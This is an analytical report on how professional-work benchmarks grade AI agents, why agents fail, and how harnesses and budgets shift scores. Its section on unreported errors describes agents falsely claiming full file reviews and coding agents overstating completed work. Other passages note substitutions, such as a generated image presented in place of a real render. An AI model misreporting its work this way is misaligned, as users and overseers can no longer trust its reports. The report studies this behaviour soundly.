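Some suites give partial credit only after the work has passed an essential check. Sun and colleagues call this gate-and-score, and it is the most common grading pattern in ALE. In a manufacturing task, for example, a script may first test whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. The task scores zero if it would; otherwise, the script measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. Other tasks have a simpler gate, such as whether the output file opens without an error.

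ALE's mean scores therefore also reflect some all-or-nothing grading. The 11.2% on the hardest tier is the mean after the gates were applied, and some of the zeros may have gone to nearly complete work with one disqualifying fault.

Gates can also penalise harm instead of incompleteness. AutomationBench-AA tests agents on workflows across simulated business applications. It separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it achieved.

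The second version of the legal suite added a gate of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a deliverable with a material hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader about something substantive. In early December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with 20.8%, having met 94.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would have ranked above it on criteria met, at 96.0%, but scored only 8.9%. Muse Spark averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law.

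### Moving the pass mark

Developers who grade on a continuous scale still have to choose a pass mark to report a pass rate. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a published experiment. For each task, a script scores several subtasks from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The headline pass rate uses a pass mark of 0.95. The best model, Grok 4.5 in the Terminus-2 harness, passed 28.3% of the tasks at that mark and 19.6% when only a perfect 1.0 counted. Its mean score was 0.51.

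Li and colleagues also report how all 782 runs were distributed, which makes it possible to calculate the pass rate at lower marks.

| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Pass rate across all models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |

Lowering the pass mark from 1.00 to 0.75 raises the pass rate more than fivefold, but 82% of runs still fail, and 31% of all runs score below 0.05. Most failures on this suite are far from complete, so the strict pass mark is not the main reason for its low scores.

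A strict pass mark also makes it harder to compare weak agents. Ten of the 17 models passed nothing at 1.00, so their pass rates can't be used to rank them. Kimi K2.6 passed nothing even at 0.95, but it had five runs between 0.75 and 0.95, including one at 0.94. The mean score separates models like this from ones that barely started.

Mean score and full-pass rate can also rank agents differently. On ALE's easiest tier, GPT-5.5 had a higher mean score in ALE-Claw, a simple harness that Sun and colleagues built, than in Codex (67.4% against 64.7%), but a lower full-pass rate (32.8% against 38.1%).

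Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, show that the choice of what to grade can matter as much as the pass mark. Their suite has 11 projects, such as a refinancing and an audit, divided into 150 subtasks. New documents and client feedback arrive as the work goes on, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best results, which can be reported in three ways:

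- It averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks.
- It scored at least 90 on half of the subtasks.
- It averaged 65.0 on the final packages of files.

The 50% depends on a pass mark, but the drop from 79.8 to 65.0 doesn't, because both scores are averages. Graders of the final package also check whether its files agree with each other and whether the client could use them together. All seven agents scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final packages than on the subtasks. In a due diligence project, Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks and 54.6 on the package. Partial credit on separate tasks can therefore make an agent look more useful than it would be on a whole project.

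The pass mark also changes the apparent gap between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex trailed Claude by 1.3 points on the final packages, but by 14 points on the share of subtasks scoring at least 90.

### One attempt or eight

A score also depends on how many attempts an agent gets and how many must succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all *k* succeed. The two are equal when *k* is 1.

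Gemini 3 Flash ran each of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks eight times. It passed 24.0% of attempts (pass@1), 36.7% of tasks at least once (pass@8) and 13.4% of tasks all eight times (pass^8). GPT-5.2 had a higher pass@8, 40.0%, but a lower pass^8, 11.0%. Flash always passed about 64 tasks, never passed about 304, and passed the other 112 on some attempts but not others. If it had had the same 24% chance on every task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times, so the tasks clearly differ a lot in difficulty for it.

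The score on those 112 tasks depends on the rule as well as the agent's ability, because pass@8 counts them all as successes and pass^8 counts them all as failures. Pass@8 is a fair guide to practical use only when someone can pick out a correct attempt from the eight. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests often can, but a client with eight different valuations of a company may have to redo the analysis to choose between them.

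Agents with the same score on a single attempt can differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a pass@1 of 18.4%. Gemini succeeded at least once on more tasks (37.3% against 34.0%), but Claude succeeded every time on more (8.8% against 6.5%). Someone who can easily check answers would do better with Gemini, and someone who has to rely on the first answer would prefer Claude on the tasks it always gets right, if they knew which those were.

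Some suites use the stricter measure as their headline score. Artificial Analysis' AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis questions, gives credit only if all five attempts at a question are correct. An agent with a 90% chance of being correct on each attempt, independent of the others, would score 59%.

### Should a near miss count?

The case for all-or-nothing grading is that a small mistake can ruin a piece of professional work. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a task where an agent reads eight contracts, finds the clauses that take effect if the company changes hands, and writes a memo for the deal team and the board. Missing one material issue could change the economics of the deal or force someone to redo the analysis. Vidgen and colleagues make a similar argument for using the rule on APEX-Agents, because their experts wrote criteria only for things a finished task must have.

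Near misses can also take a lot of work to fix, even when the correction is tiny. A lawyer who receives a memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria doesn't know which one it fails, and may have to read the contracts again to find out. In one DeliverBench project, an agent running GLM 5.2 received a corrected payment amount and recorded it in the workbook's change note, but left the old amount in the schedule that fed the calculations. Changing one cell would fix this, but a reviewer who trusted the note wouldn't check it.

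However, a full-pass rule treats every criterion as if it were that important. The 57 criteria in Mercor's example cover nine legal issues, or about six criteria per issue. An agent could identify all nine issues and still fail because it left out one detail. Mercor's argument justifies a zero for missing a material issue, but LAB's rule is broader. Some requirements also have little to do with legal skill. Artificial Analysis' version requires the exact filename in the instructions, so a sound memo could fail because of its name. Harvey's original accepts close matches.

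Many firms also review a junior employee's draft before it reaches a client. A draft that needs two corrections may save them hours if the reviewer can find the errors quickly. People doing the same tasks might also miss a few of the 60 criteria. If experienced lawyers scored 30% under the same grading, a score of 20.8% would look much less like failure.

The value of a near miss depends mostly on how bad the error is and how hard it is to find. Liu and colleagues account for severity when they grade the final packages. Their criteria carry weights from 1 to 10, some failures subtract points, and a fatal fault sets the whole score to zero. Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach for legal work. It also publishes the share of tasks on which a model missed no more than one or two criteria, still with no credit for a material hallucination. This figure is useful to a firm that checks every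 draft, but it counts a missing detail the same as a missed legal issue.

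## What do agents get wrong on these tasks?

Strict grading explains only part of the low scores. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 130 healthcare and finance tasks, with five attempts at each. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, meeting every criterion in 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. If meeting 90% of the criteria counts as a pass, those scores rise to 62.4% and 58.3%. The best model therefore still missed more than a tenth of the experts' criteria in roughly four attempts out of ten. The lower pass mark can also let through work with a serious fault, because the criteria all count equally.

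### Misreading the job or choosing the wrong approach

Sun and colleagues used AI models to sort the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on ALE's public tasks. They don't give the number of failures, but the agent's 13.2% pass rate implies about 130, including some timeouts that they left out of the sorting. OpenAI's Codex read the log of each failed run and wrote up what went wrong, and then GPT-4o, a model from 2024, assigned each write-up to a category.

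| Kind of failure | Share | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), stopping early or leaving out deliverables (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Gaps in specialist knowledge (25%), invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong format or location (10%), bugs (8%), trouble with a graphical interface (4%) |

Approach and understanding together account for 78% of the failures. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, but their figures support a weaker claim. Gaps in specialist knowledge make up only 25%, less than wrong strategy, a category that by definition excludes errors due to ignorance of the field. The two categories are also hard to separate, because GPT-4o was told to choose the knowledge category whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake, which is true of most mistakes. The combined 78% doesn't depend on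 how failures are divided between the two, but it is based on one model's reading of another model's summaries, with no human check.

In one failed visual effects run, the agent received a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a reference picture of the finished shot. It had to replace the green screen with the intended sky and match the picture. The agent used DaVinci Resolve, a professional video editor, to export a plausible clip of a bird and sky, but the bird's relation to the background didn't match the reference. It scored zero. The agent could operate the editor well enough, but it had misunderstood what the shot should look like.

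In another run, the agent had nine chest X-rays on which two readers had drawn different boxes around a possible area of collapsed lung. It had to choose the better box for each X-ray. It examined a few images in detail and decided the rest from the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. The three files it delivered covered all nine cases, but it scored 0.33.

### Missing what an expert would raise unasked

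DAYJOB's requests omit many details. In healthcare they average 49 words, compared with 337 for GDPval's public tasks, and the agent has to use about 20 files to work out what the job involves.

The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 tasks, and passing one requires meeting 95% of its criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate in October, at 10.8%. In one task, a client, Anna, asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before selling it can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Anna moved out in August 2024, so both dates meet this rule, but she could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. OpenAI's Astra never identified this deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus identified it in all five.

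Opus's success shows the task was possible, but Opus also makes errors of judgement. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI describes this as a plan built on an unverified assumption.

People could disagree about whether Anna's adviser should fail for this omission. She asked about two dates and got a correct answer on both, and the deadline matters only if the sale slips by more than seven months. An urgent-care task that Finley and colleagues describe is much less debatable. A clinician has diagnosed a patient with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that usually passes, and wants some lab results interpreted before sending the patient home on the steroid prednisone. The patient's chart also records slightly slurred speech, and neck pain after moving heavy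 furniture. These can be signs of a torn artery in the neck, which can cause a stroke.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found the patient's discharge reasonable. A Grok model given the same record recommended holding the discharge for emergency evaluation and imaging. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had the medical knowledge but did not act on it, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for this failure.

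Finley and colleagues chose such cases from the failed attempts, where Claude Opus 4.8 had judged every criterion. They don't count failures by kind, so we can't tell from these cases how common each kind is.

Professionals can often ask a colleague for a missing fact, but DAYJOB's instructions rule this out. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask by placing them in a simulated organisation. In 274 failed checks, the agent relied on summaries, logs or assumptions when someone else had the real answer. Poor timing was more common. In 573 failed checks the agent waited past a known deadline, and in 450 it signed off hours before the end of the shift, leaving later messages unanswered. A suite that provides one brief and collects the files at the end can't detect these errors.

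### Losing facts among many files

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026, it divided the models into three tiers by the share of rubric checks they passed and compared how the models in each tier failed. The weaker models most often failed at basic execution, by missing relevant files or submitting unusable work or nothing at all. The stronger models more often left out requirements, including some that appear only in the source files. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common in every tier.

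The launch article doesn't say who or what sorted the failures, and it gives only the share of each kind within a tier, not counts. A larger share of missed requirements among strong models therefore doesn't mean that they miss more requirements than weak models do. The share is larger because strong models have fewer failures of other kinds. The findings also predate the latest models, including the three at the top of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in early December, which all came out in September or later.

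AA-Briefcase's tasks are private, but a DAYJOB task shows how an agent can read the right files and still miss the important fact. Someone preparing a new client's first fund reports asks whether there is any reason not to send the reports that day. The pack has 13 files. A Bloomberg screen attached to an email gives the price of one share in South African cents, but a typed table in the same email gives the currency as rand, which is worth 100 times as much. Whoever entered the price used rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth about $26 million.

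GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller errors in the pack, which together understated the fund by $132,000. It recommended holding the reports and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay them. It missed a much larger error, so a client who corrected only the two in its memo would have released reports that overstated the fund by $25.7 million.

Other agents built consistent analyses on wrong inputs. Qwen 3.8 Max compared the cost of printing cheques in-house with that of outsourcing, and recommended outsourcing. But it had counted electronic payments such as payroll and taxes as printed cheques, which gave 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. At 138 cheques, outsourcing costs more. Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to borrow for a new store, using forecasts that added returned goods to sales for five stores instead of subtracting them. With returns subtracted, the loan breaks a limit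 on the company's debt. A reviewer who checked only the later arithmetic could miss either mistake.

Agents can also lose track of what work remains. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests agents that look for tasks in a simulated workplace. Over 51 runs, the agents raised 1,663 items that did not need their attention. In 60% of these cases, the workspace showed that someone had answered the request on an earlier day. This redundant work does not lower an agent's score on the graded tasks.

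### Weak visual, audio and 3D work

For RLI's first round, in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written reasons that human evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations of work by six agents. One deliverable could have several faults:

- 45.6% were of poor quality.
- 35.7% were incomplete.
- 17.6% had corrupt or empty files, or files in unusable formats.
- 14.8% had parts that did not match, such as a house that looked different in each 3D view.

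Some of these failures were obvious. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, child-like drawings made of basic shapes, and floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. Such work would fail under any plausible grading standard, because a client would not pay for it.

The Center for AI Safety's examples from July 2026 show failures that are harder to spot. One project was a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company, with a voice recording as the only input. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced smoother animations than earlier models did, and their animations followed the voice better. For an apartment bathroom redesign, the newer models drew more accurate floor plans and made more detailed 3D models. Even so, the Center judged that none of Fable 5's three showcased deliverables, including the ring, would pass as finished work.

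These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each fault now occurs. The 2025 percentages, by contrast, count the faults in a whole round. Fable 5.2's much higher automation rate in November means its work was acceptable on many projects that Fable 5 had failed.

Agents struggle with moving images and sound partly because they can't judge them from a single frame or file. In an ALE task, Opus 4.7 had to rig a 3D singer and copy the movements in a reference video. A still frame from its video looked valid, but the video lasted about 4 seconds instead of 13.6, and the agent had toned down the movement to reduce distortion in the figure. The result scored 0.43. In July, the Center for AI Safety listed playtesting a real-time game as work that a skilled person can do quickly but models still could not.

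### Using scripts in place of professional software

According to Sun and colleagues, 34% of ALE's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, but most agents used such software little and wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge, but scripts may suit the agents better. In Artificial Analysis's office tests, the top models scored two to three points higher when they edited the files with code instead of through a browser, at a half to a third of the cost.

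Scripts and other substitutes become a problem when they can't do something that the professional program can. The bathroom project asked for realistic pictures of the new design, which a designer would render from the 3D model. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, so the picture did not show the design that the client would receive. A reviewer would have to open the model to notice the substitution.

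Agents can also score low when they use the right program. In an ALE task on injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, Opus 4.7 opened the simulation program Moldex3D and began to set up the process. The task required pressures, forces and times from the finished simulation, accurate to within 1%. The agent submitted its own estimates for some of these numbers and scored 0.48.

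*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks from a suite that covers 26 engineering programs. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. All seven did worse on tasks that required the graphical interface than on command-line tasks, although the tasks themselves also differed. When a task required several programs, each using the previous one's output, only 3.6% of runs succeeded. An early error can spoil every later step. Some failed runs reached the limit on the number of steps, so this limit may explain part of the low scores.

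### Which failures have newer models overcome?

The best models have now largely mastered operating ordinary office software. In Artificial Analysis' December tests, five models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. One of them was Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range, so the skill is no longer limited to the most expensive models. Judging by AA-Briefcase's tiers, it is now mostly weaker models that fail to produce a usable file. In AutoBuddy, two small, older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (71 times per run) and GPT-5.4 mini (35 times), were responsible for most of the cases where an agent took on a request addressed to a colleague.

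Some progress has been fast. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. Between the two, the full-pass rate on DAYJOB rose from 8.4% to 24.7% in healthcare and from 11.3% to 23.9% in finance. A mistake that an older model made in these case studies may therefore no longer occur in its successor.

Agents still misread screens in late 2026. Artificial Analysis audited the points that seven models lost in its office tests and found that reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. The leading models lost few points, but a misread figure can matter more in a long analysis than in a short office task.

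Models also still miss needs that the user did not state. *EverydayBench* (2026) compares a group of frontier models with a group of low-cost ones on 77 everyday digital tasks. The frontier group received 9.0 deductions per 100 graded components for deliverables that met the explicit request but missed an implicit need, and the low-cost group received 9.6. For all errors in misunderstanding what the user wanted, the totals were about 16 and 22. The frontier models' advantage in working out what the user wanted therefore comes almost entirely from making fewer errors of other kinds.

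Research errors differ more between the two groups. Two thirds of the frontier group's research deductions were for values that the cited page did not support, while the low-cost group more often left out required items. A reader can spot an empty table row at a glance, but has to open the cited page to find an unsupported number. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that take longer to find.

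### Errors that agents do not report

An agent can limit the damage from a mistake by checking its work and saying what remains uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures on RLI to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites. On AA-Briefcase in June, the models that presented their work best looked at their finished pages far more often. Claude Fable 5 averaged 21 visual inspections per task and Opus 4.8 averaged 12, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 0.1. These models differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much inspection alone would help.

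In Artificial Analysis' office tests, 400 finished attempts lost points. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. Artificial Analysis only gives a combined total for all the models, but weaker models probably produced most of these attempts, since the best ones lose few points. The set-up may have encouraged such reports, because the prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete.

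Most of these reports may have been honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a number on a screenshot may have no sign that anything is wrong, and looking again may not help. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent's report contradicts its own records. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as by auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of proofs. Each set fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A program then checked which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Claude Opus 4.8 compared this record with what the agent had told the user.

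The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
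| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Fable 5 read every file more often than the other three models did, but when it didn't, it usually claimed that it had. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read. A user who relied on either model's report would probably not know to check the unread files.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Agents read more of the material when they were required to delegate work to subagents, which are copies that each take part of the job. A large majority of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading. The models tested predate the autumn 2026 releases, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

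Coding agents make similar claims about work they have only partly done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims studied, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. After two tests passed, the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but under some conditions that the tests had not covered, its code stopped before creating the indexes.

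Most suites give a failed deliverable the same zero whether or not the agent warned the user, but the warning can make a large difference to the user. A radiologist who is warned that four of nine X-rays still need a proper look knows where to start, while one who receives a confident report on all nine has to check every case or trust the result. One remedy is to have a second agent check the work, as in RLI's July round. The Center for AI Safety had found that agents were too optimistic about their own output, and it reports that the second agent improved the results.

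## How much do tools, time and budget change the score?

The second agent was part of a larger change in how the Center for AI Safety tested models on RLI. By July 2026, agents also had far more time and software than those tested at launch. The same model can score differently when these conditions change, so a score applies to a model in a particular harness, with a particular time limit and budget.

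Because tools, time and budget affect the score, a failure is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success. An agent that delivers a good floor plan can draw one, but an agent that runs out of time after an hour might still succeed if given longer. A setup under-elicits a model when the same model would do better work with a better setup.

### RLI's two setups

According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first RLI runs had one hour per project and little relevant software. The professionals had taken 28.9 hours on average. One of the two in-house harnesses gave agents a Linux desktop. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents used less capable programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD. The other harness worked through a command line and pushed agents towards separate models for images, video and voice. Agents made videos with Google's Veo 3 Preview, which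 often garbled text, so the score partly reflected Veo's limitations.

Besides the 24-hour limit and the larger set of programs, the July 2026 setup included an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for tasks that needed one, such as rendering. The critic kept sending work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had $50 per project, while Claude Fable 5 had $150 because its tokens cost more. The Center chose these limits so that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects. The applications still ran on Linux, so projects that called for Photoshop were still awkward.

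The poor setup used at launch explains little of RLI's low launch score. RLI's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had added software and greatly extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%. If the upgrade did no harm and Opus 4.5 was at least as capable as the launch models, those models would probably have scored no more than about 4% with the new setup. The best launch score was 2.5%, so the better setup might have added about four projects out of 240.

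### Why the gain can't be split cleanly

Before July, the highest published automation rate was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Fable 5 then reached 15.8%, an increase from 10 projects to 38. The models and the setup changed at the same time, and the Center reports no run of an older model in the new setup.

In the July round, Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, both working in Claude Code with the same software and a critic. Fable 5's larger budget was meant to offset its higher prices, so most of this 18-project difference probably comes from the model. The rest of the increase, 10 projects, came with two changes at once, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and from Claude Cowork to the July setup, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

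Running Opus 4.6 in the July setup would help. With a limit of $50 per project, the model would cost at most $12,000. Evaluation would take about 137 hours in total, with three evaluators per project each spending the launch average of 11.4 minutes.

Even that run wouldn't settle how much credit each change deserves, because a harness can help one model more than another. ALE shows how large this effect can be. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both Codex and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework, with these overall full-pass rates:

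| Model | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 21.1% |

GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw scores 13.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 in Codex, but there is no single way to divide that gain between the model and the harness. Changing the harness from Codex to OpenClaw first adds 13.3 points, and the new model then adds 0.6. Changing the model first adds 16.8 points, and the new harness then lowers the score by 2.9.

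GPT-5.4 scored unusually low in Codex. Its mean score on ALE's easiest tier was 22.8% in Codex and 57.8% in OpenClaw, so near misses don't explain the gap, though a technical fault might. Even so, a reader who saw only the Codex results would think GPT-5.5 was far better than GPT-5.4, when the two scored almost the same in OpenClaw.

### When the choice of harness matters less

Sun and colleagues conclude that, among well-engineered systems, ALE scores vary about three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness. GPT-5.5's full-pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points. With OpenClaw as the fixed harness, 14 models ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points.

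The ratio depends on which models are compared. The 14 include some much cheaper and weaker models that few buyers would weigh against GPT-5.5. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spanned 7.0 points in OpenClaw. Opus 4.7's score alone varied by 7.2 points between Claude Code (13.2%) and the coding tool Cursor (20.4%). For someone choosing between leading models, the harness could matter as much as the model.

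The Opus 4.7 result also casts some doubt on RLI's July method. The Center for AI Safety says it runs each model in the strongest industry harness for its family, which for Anthropic's models meant Claude Code. But a developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. On ALE, Claude Code came fourth of the five harnesses that Sun and colleagues tried with Opus 4.7, behind Cursor, ALE-Claw (18.4%) and OpenClaw (15.1%) and slightly ahead of the coding agent Droid (12.8%). The order could differ on RLI, which has different projects and used a version of Claude Code with a critic.

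ALE-Claw helps explain why good harnesses often score alike. Sun and colleagues built it to test whether a few basic parts were enough: a single loop in which the agent acts, a set of tools, control of the graphical desktop, and compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long session so that the agent can continue. With GPT-5.5 it scored 23.0%, one point below Codex. Once a harness has these parts, further refinements seem to add little for a strong model.

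On ALE, agents that cost more to run didn't reliably score much higher. Fable 5 in Claude Code cost about $2,400 across the three tiers and fully passed 22.0% of the tasks, while Cursor with its own model, Composer 2.5, cost $87 and passed 20.4%. Because these are different agents, the comparison doesn't show how either would score with a larger budget, or with a critic to help it use the money. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic enabled agents to use extra budget to produce better deliverables, but it hasn't yet published a study of how scores change with cost.

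Sun and colleagues stopped each ALE run after five hours, but only 3.8% of runs reached that limit, so a longer one could directly prevent few of the failures. It wouldn't help an agent that stops after 40 minutes because it wrongly thinks it has finished.

### Can too many tools lower a score?

APEX-Agents gives its agents 79 tools for tasks such as listing files, running code or editing the footer of a document. The harness is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. The model also has to add tools to its context or remove them as it works.

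Brand and Burnham suspect that this design holds models back. Many of the tools only wrap well-known Python packages for editing Word and PowerPoint files. Models were probably trained on a lot of code that uses these packages, but they have to learn the wrappers' syntax during the task. Brand and Burnham expect models would do better with a coding harness such as Claude Code.

They didn't test how much the choice of harness changes the APEX-Agents score, and the effect could be small. About nine in ten APEX-Agents tasks need only a written reply, so the tools for editing documents matter mainly for the rest. A long list of tools could still make an agent perform worse on any task. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, editing files with code instead of through a browser raised the top models' scores by only two to three points. A gain of that size on APEX-Agents would leave most of the tasks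 unsolved. Running one model on the same tasks in both harnesses would measure the effect, and anyone with the budget could do it because all 480 tasks are public.

### One model, 100% and 70.3%

A much larger effect appears on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games show what can happen when a harness lacks something a model relies on, though they are not professional work. An agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people took.

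ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026. This score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

The two setups differ mainly in what information the model keeps as it works. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction in long sessions.

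OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Without them, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model no longer had access to its early moves.

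Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000, because in the standard harness the model has to keep rediscovering the rules, and each time adds to the bill. All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

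The choice of harness also changes which model leads:

| Model (release, 2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's results page gives one score per model, so placing Fable 5.2's 97.7% in the adapter column is an inference. Faisal reports 81.2% as the highest score in the standard harness, so the 97.7% must come from another setup. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 in the adapter. The four models' scores span 31 points in the standard harness but are within 2.5 points of each other in the adapter, where they are close to saturation.

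These gaps are far larger than the ones between harnesses for GPT-5.5 on ALE. This is probably because the ALE harnesses are all full agent systems with some way of managing a long session, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness deliberately leaves most of that to the model. A low score from a very simple harness is therefore less trustworthy than a low score found with several mature harnesses.

Outside developers have gone further by building harnesses for the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the official score comes from unpublished games and outside developers normally have only the public ones. Strands was also testing its own product.

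*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Frieder also changed how the model ran and, in one of the selected entries, used weights that had been trained further. He attributes the result to the combination of many choices rather than to any single component.

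### Which setup is the right one?

ARC Prize argues that a common harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Both arguments make sense for a test of how well a model learns something new with little help.

However, a common harness can still favor some models. Losing its reasoning between moves hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and says it will label each one, but the labels are easily lost when scores are quoted. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates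 ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is true only with the adapter.

OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings that customers use. This is a better rule for professional work, because nobody would choose an agent that forgets its reasoning after every click. GDPval's first tests came close to following it. OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for running code, much as in ChatGPT, and ran Claude through Anthropic's website. But Brand and Burnham found no details of how OpenAI ran Gemini or Grok. Such a test compares products, so a company can gain points by improving its app without changing its model. OpenAI also has an interest in the rule, since its own models scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with these settings.

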